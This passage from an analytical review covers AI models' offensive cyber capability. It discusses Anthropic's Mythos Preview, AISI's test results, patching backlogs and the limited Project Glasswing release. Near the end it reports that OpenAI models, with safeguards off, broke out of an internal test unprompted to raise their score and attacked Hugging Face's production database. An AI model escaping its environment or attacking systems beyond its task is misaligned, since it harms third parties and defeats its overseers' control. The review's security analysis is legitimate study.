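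Both simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then tested a newer version of the model and reported the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each is too few to rank the two models on that simulation, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Both had close to perfect scores on AISI's six longest individual tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight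 hours. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence that the newer version leads, because no model had finished that simulation before.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, takes AISI's April results as support for Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. The results support a slightly different claim, because AISI tested whether the model could break into systems that AISI staff had made vulnerable on purpose, not whether it could find unknown flaws in mature software. Willison also repeats the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the results kept improving as AISI spent more on computing. AISI found no sign that the improvement was levelling off at its limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt. A model's score therefore depends partly on the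 tester's budget, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between studies with different budgets.

### The claims that Anthropic withheld

Schneier also complained that Anthropic refused to release details and asked people to trust it. People can use the fifteen hash commitments to check its claims only once Anthropic publishes the documents behind them. On 17 July 2026, Carlini and colleagues' post still showed only the hash for the flaw in the virtual machine monitor. That didn't break their promise, because the 135-day limit had not yet passed for any flaw they reported after 4 March. For flaws they reported in April, the last deadline fell on 12 September. If any document for those flaws was still unpublished after that date, Anthropic missed its own deadline.

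Public patches have made some of the claims checkable. David and Gervais searched Anthropic's materials for operating-system and other systems flaws that outsiders could study in full, and found the six in their test. Even then, they had to infer some of the FFmpeg cases from who wrote the fixes. They left out the flaws in closed-source browsers and in firmware (the software built into devices), as well as the exploits behind the hashes, because outsiders couldn't inspect them. Many of the April report's most dramatic claims concern these flaws and exploits. The later benchmarks make such exploits more believable, but they can't confirm any particular one.

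Anthropic's May update added evidence on logic flaws, where the April report's evidence was weakest. It named a vulnerability in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use. The model had written an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Other researchers can examine the flaw because it has a public identifier, CVE-2026-5194, and a patch, but it is only one example.

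Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that people could still exploit, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts, false alarms and failed searches behind its results. David and Gervais argue that any scientific test has to report these, because reporting only the best findings can make a search look very successful. In April, Anthropic gave run counts and costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Similar figures for the browsers and the thousands of other findings would let outsiders judge how reliable the model is without revealing where the flaws are.

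## Does the capability favour attackers or defenders, and was limiting release justified?

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. But they also expect a difficult transition in which attackers could have the advantage, and they base their case for limiting the release on that risk.

### The comparison with fuzzing

When security researchers first ran fuzzers at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing has since become a standard defence. Carlini's team thinks language models will follow the same course, and that developers will eventually use them to fix flaws before new code ships and attackers can exploit it. Until then, attackers could gain if AI companies are careless about who gets such models, so the team wanted to give defenders of the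 most important software a head start.

The analogy with fuzzers is weak because a fuzzer only produces an input that crashes a program, while Mythos Preview can also do much of the work of turning a crash into an attack. A developer can start on a fix with the crashing input, but an attacker still has most of the work to do. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crash may give an attacker nothing useful, and that an exploit that works in a test may fail against a well-defended target. Cheng and colleagues name Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

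Defenders also get more from the model than from a fuzzer. They can use a working exploit to tell which flaws are urgent, and the model can draft patches. But they still have to test a patch, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Even if the model speeds up the writing of patches and exploits equally, the defender's other steps take as long as before. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable guide to what may happen with new code, but a poor guide to the transition, when most of the flawed software is already installed.

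The long-run prediction also depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, fixing 100 hardly hinders an attacker who needs one, but if it has 20, fixing 15 could help a great deal, especially if attackers would have found the same 15. Copies of Mythos Preview tended to find the same bugs unless the team pointed them at different files. This suggests that defenders who search first will remove many of the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would find, though nobody knows how many would be left.

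### Less time to patch, and weaker obstacles

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't updated. According to Carlini and colleagues, this used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. In their Linux trial, Mythos Preview needed only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it.

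If an organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, it is exposed for 29 days when attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, and for 42 days when they need one day. The slow installation accounts for most of the exposure in both cases. The larger change may be that attackers exploit more flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company VulnCheck that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year. Many more could become worth exploiting if exploits took less work to write.

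*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) takes the 43-day median from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so had risen from 32 days to 43. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so the repair problem was already getting worse without it.

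The model also weakens protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious. An expert may give up on a target that needs another week of fiddly work, but a model can keep going. For example, the FreeBSD exploit was too long for a single message, so Mythos Preview split it across six. Carlini and colleagues think hard barriers will keep their value. Their examples include random memory addresses and the rule that a program may not run code from memory it can write to. The model did get past random addresses on Linux, but only by finding a second flaw that revealed them, and Linux's combined defences kept out its remote attacks.

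Some official security ratings also depend on attacks being tedious. Sistany describes how evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, can certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certified level allows for. A model that lets attackers exploit those flaws with little effort could suddenly make such a rating wrong, and the scheme does not require a new evaluation when attacks become easier.

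But cheaper exploits don't necessarily lead to more break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, often a stolen password or a deceptive email. In Verizon's 2025 data, attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 22%. Attackers' reliance on other methods should limit the damage at first, but the same reasoning implies that they will switch to exploits once those become the cheaper option.

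### What defenders should do

Carlini and colleagues' most important advice is to install updates faster. They recommend turning on automatic updates wherever possible and treating any update that fixes a security flaw in a third-party component as urgent. They say software companies should release fixes as soon as they are ready, even if no attacks have begun, instead of holding them for the next scheduled update. They also advise organisations to decide in advance how to handle a critical flaw in old, unsupported software, and to use models to sort bug reports and security alerts.

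In May, Anthropic also recommended measures that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and detailed logs. These recommendations are old, but they are probably the most useful ones for an organisation that can't update quickly.

Few organisations can install every patch at once. A June directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, allows for this. As Sistany explains, it gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them leave the least dangerous until the next major upgrade. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but the ranking depends partly on how likely attackers are to find and use a flaw, and a model like Mythos Preview changes that likelihood.

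### Finding has outrun fixing

Within weeks, Anthropic's own programme was reporting flaws faster than developers could fix them. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some developers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

The developers were still within the usual 90 days, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches released without a public notice. It said severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only the flaws already patched, so the average would rise as developers patched the other 455.

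Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Anthropic reported that customers had used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It didn't say how severe these were, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the open-source delay comes from volunteers' limited time and the work of coordinating with them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs found with Mythos Preview as high-severity, and it had paid staff and the systems to check the bugs, fix them and release the patches.

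Pesoli and colleagues roughly estimate what it would cost to have experts check the 112 reports from the Firefox search with Opus 4.6. They assume that each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. The total would be between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. These estimates are based on assumptions, not Mozilla's actual costs, and they exclude writing and testing the patches. Checking the reports would cost the same even if the model's search were free. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that a report with a reliable reproduction, a patch and tests is now worth much more to developers than another suspected bug.

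The next detailed count comes from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
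| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity emphasises that developers had fixed only 0.8% of the 26,153 findings. That figure makes developers look slower than they were, because most of the findings hadn't been reported to them. They had fixed about 8% of the roughly 2,545 that had. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would raise that share to 17%. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts, and doing so would require better records from Anthropic.

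He also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings are real, because withdrawals outnumber fixes. But Anthropic can withdraw a report in a moment, while a fix can take months. Withdrawals make up about 9% of the ledger, roughly what we would expect if the claim were true. His point about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the developers only 51.3%. When developers are short of time, overstated ratings can lead them to fix a moderate flaw before a dangerous one.

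Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers. When a finding goes unreviewed for months, defenders therefore lose part of the advantage that early access was meant to give them.

Sistany argues that the danger now lies less in unknown flaws than in known ones that nobody has fixed, and proposes measuring the share of known flaws that a company fixes before each release. If it finds 100 and fixes 60, the share is 60%. If a better model finds 500 and the company fixes 150, the share falls to 30%, even though the software has 90 fewer flaws than it would have had with the old model. The measure is useful for spotting an overloaded repair team, but a falling share doesn't by itself mean that users are less safe. The 350 unfixed flaws would have been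 there anyway, but the company now has a list of them, which would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it. The flaws left over are also likely to include the hardest to fix, such as mistakes in a system's basic design, since companies tend to do the easy repairs first.

### Did early access strengthen defence?

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides the best evidence so far. He compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing (IBM and the 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from its models. He counted each firm's published vulnerabilities every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how much more the counts rose among the Glasswing firms after they got access. This method assumes that the two groups' counts would have grown at the same rate without the model, though they can start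 at different levels.

The Glasswing firms' count rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or around 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. High-impact vulnerabilities rose even more, as did flaws that firms found themselves, which went from about 4 per firm each month to 32. The typical time between registering a vulnerability and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports.

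However, the firms' own discoveries account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Mosk doesn't know who found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities, so the firms' true share may be higher. But other AI tools were improving at the same time, and outside researchers may have used them mainly on well-known American products. If so, some of the 120% would have happened without Project Glasswing.

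Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, which resemble them more than the Chinese firms do, and found an increase of about 40%. He ended this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also fairly small in those first two months, so the two comparisons don't really conflict. The larger estimate depends on later months, for which only the Chinese comparison is available.

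The extra discoveries did not noticeably slow the repair of flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. A backlog could still be growing, since the data don't include unfixed flaws. The 13 firms published about 470 extra vulnerabilities a month, while Anthropic's partners said they had found more than ten thousand severe ones in the first month.

Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. The lower share doesn't by itself show that defenders gained, because it also falls when firms publish more vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 377 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms published twice as many and attackers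 still exploited 6.5, the share would halve.

The result is modestly reassuring about the risk that attackers will use patches as a guide. Hundreds of additional disclosures a month didn't lead to a detectable rise in attacks, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. He can't observe whether users installed the fixes, and he assumes that attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. We can therefore infer little from his results about what will happen once attackers have a similar model.

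### The case for going slowly

Project Glasswing began with its launch partners, mostly large American technology companies, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 initial partners. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations.

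Anthropic said it did not release the model more widely because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Building them is difficult because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A request to find a flaw in a server program and prove that it is exploitable could come from the program's developer or from a criminal, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal would also block the developer.

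A head start can help defenders even if everyone eventually gets the AI model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which an attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender must find the same flaw, then write, test and release a patch. A better AI model raises the chance of completing a step in each round. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect and assumes that releasing a finished patch always takes one round.

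| Chance of completing a step per round | Average time to an exploit | Average time to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for both sides | 8 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 50% for both sides | 4 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 25% for the attacker, 50% for the defender | 8 rounds | 7 rounds |

If both sides get the better model, the attacker stays ahead. The patch comes out slightly ahead if only the defender gets it, although users still have to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues also find in their full model that early access for defenders gives the best result. They estimated the two sides' abilities by prompting a panel of language models, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Their model also treats all defenders as one player, whereas in reality a small company without access faces the same attackers as a Glasswing partner.

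This unequal access is the most serious objection to the policy. Independent researchers and most small organisations had no access at first, and Chinese and Russian firms remained excluded. Mosk compares the effect to an export control set by a private company. However, the partners' software has billions of users, who all benefit from its fixes. Mosk also found that outside researchers moved towards code that the partners' search hadn't covered, so some of the benefit spread further. A general release would have treated defenders more equally, but it would have given attackers access too.

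Anthropic also had commercial reasons to favour the arrangement. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good publicity, and Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch. After using up to $100 million in free credits, participants would pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, and independent tests support its claim about exploits. These commercial motives are a good reason to check Anthropic's figures, but they don't make early access less useful to defenders.

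Rivals were also close behind. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and exploited 120 flaws in the ExploitGym test, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts dangerous requests, so attackers didn't simply gain that ability in April, but Anthropic's decision could only give defenders limited extra time. This makes the slow repairs especially disappointing, since a head start protects users only once developers release a fix and users install it.

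Even so, limiting the release was probably right in April, because Anthropic could widen access later but could not take back exploits that attackers had already written. The case for narrow access weakened as other developers caught up and more defenders needed the same tools. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need them.

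### Access since June

Keeping a model from the public doesn't protect anyone from its developer's own mistakes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Sistany recounts, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models used exploits they had developed, escaping through a previously unknown flaw and combining it with others to get in. They attacked without being told to, while trying to get a better score on the test.

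The US government also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for stronger capabilities and fewer automatic blocks on their requests. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Existing Glasswing members move to the "Specialized Access" tier. Security teams outside Glasswing can therefore apply to use a newer Mythos model, but still need Anthropic's approval.
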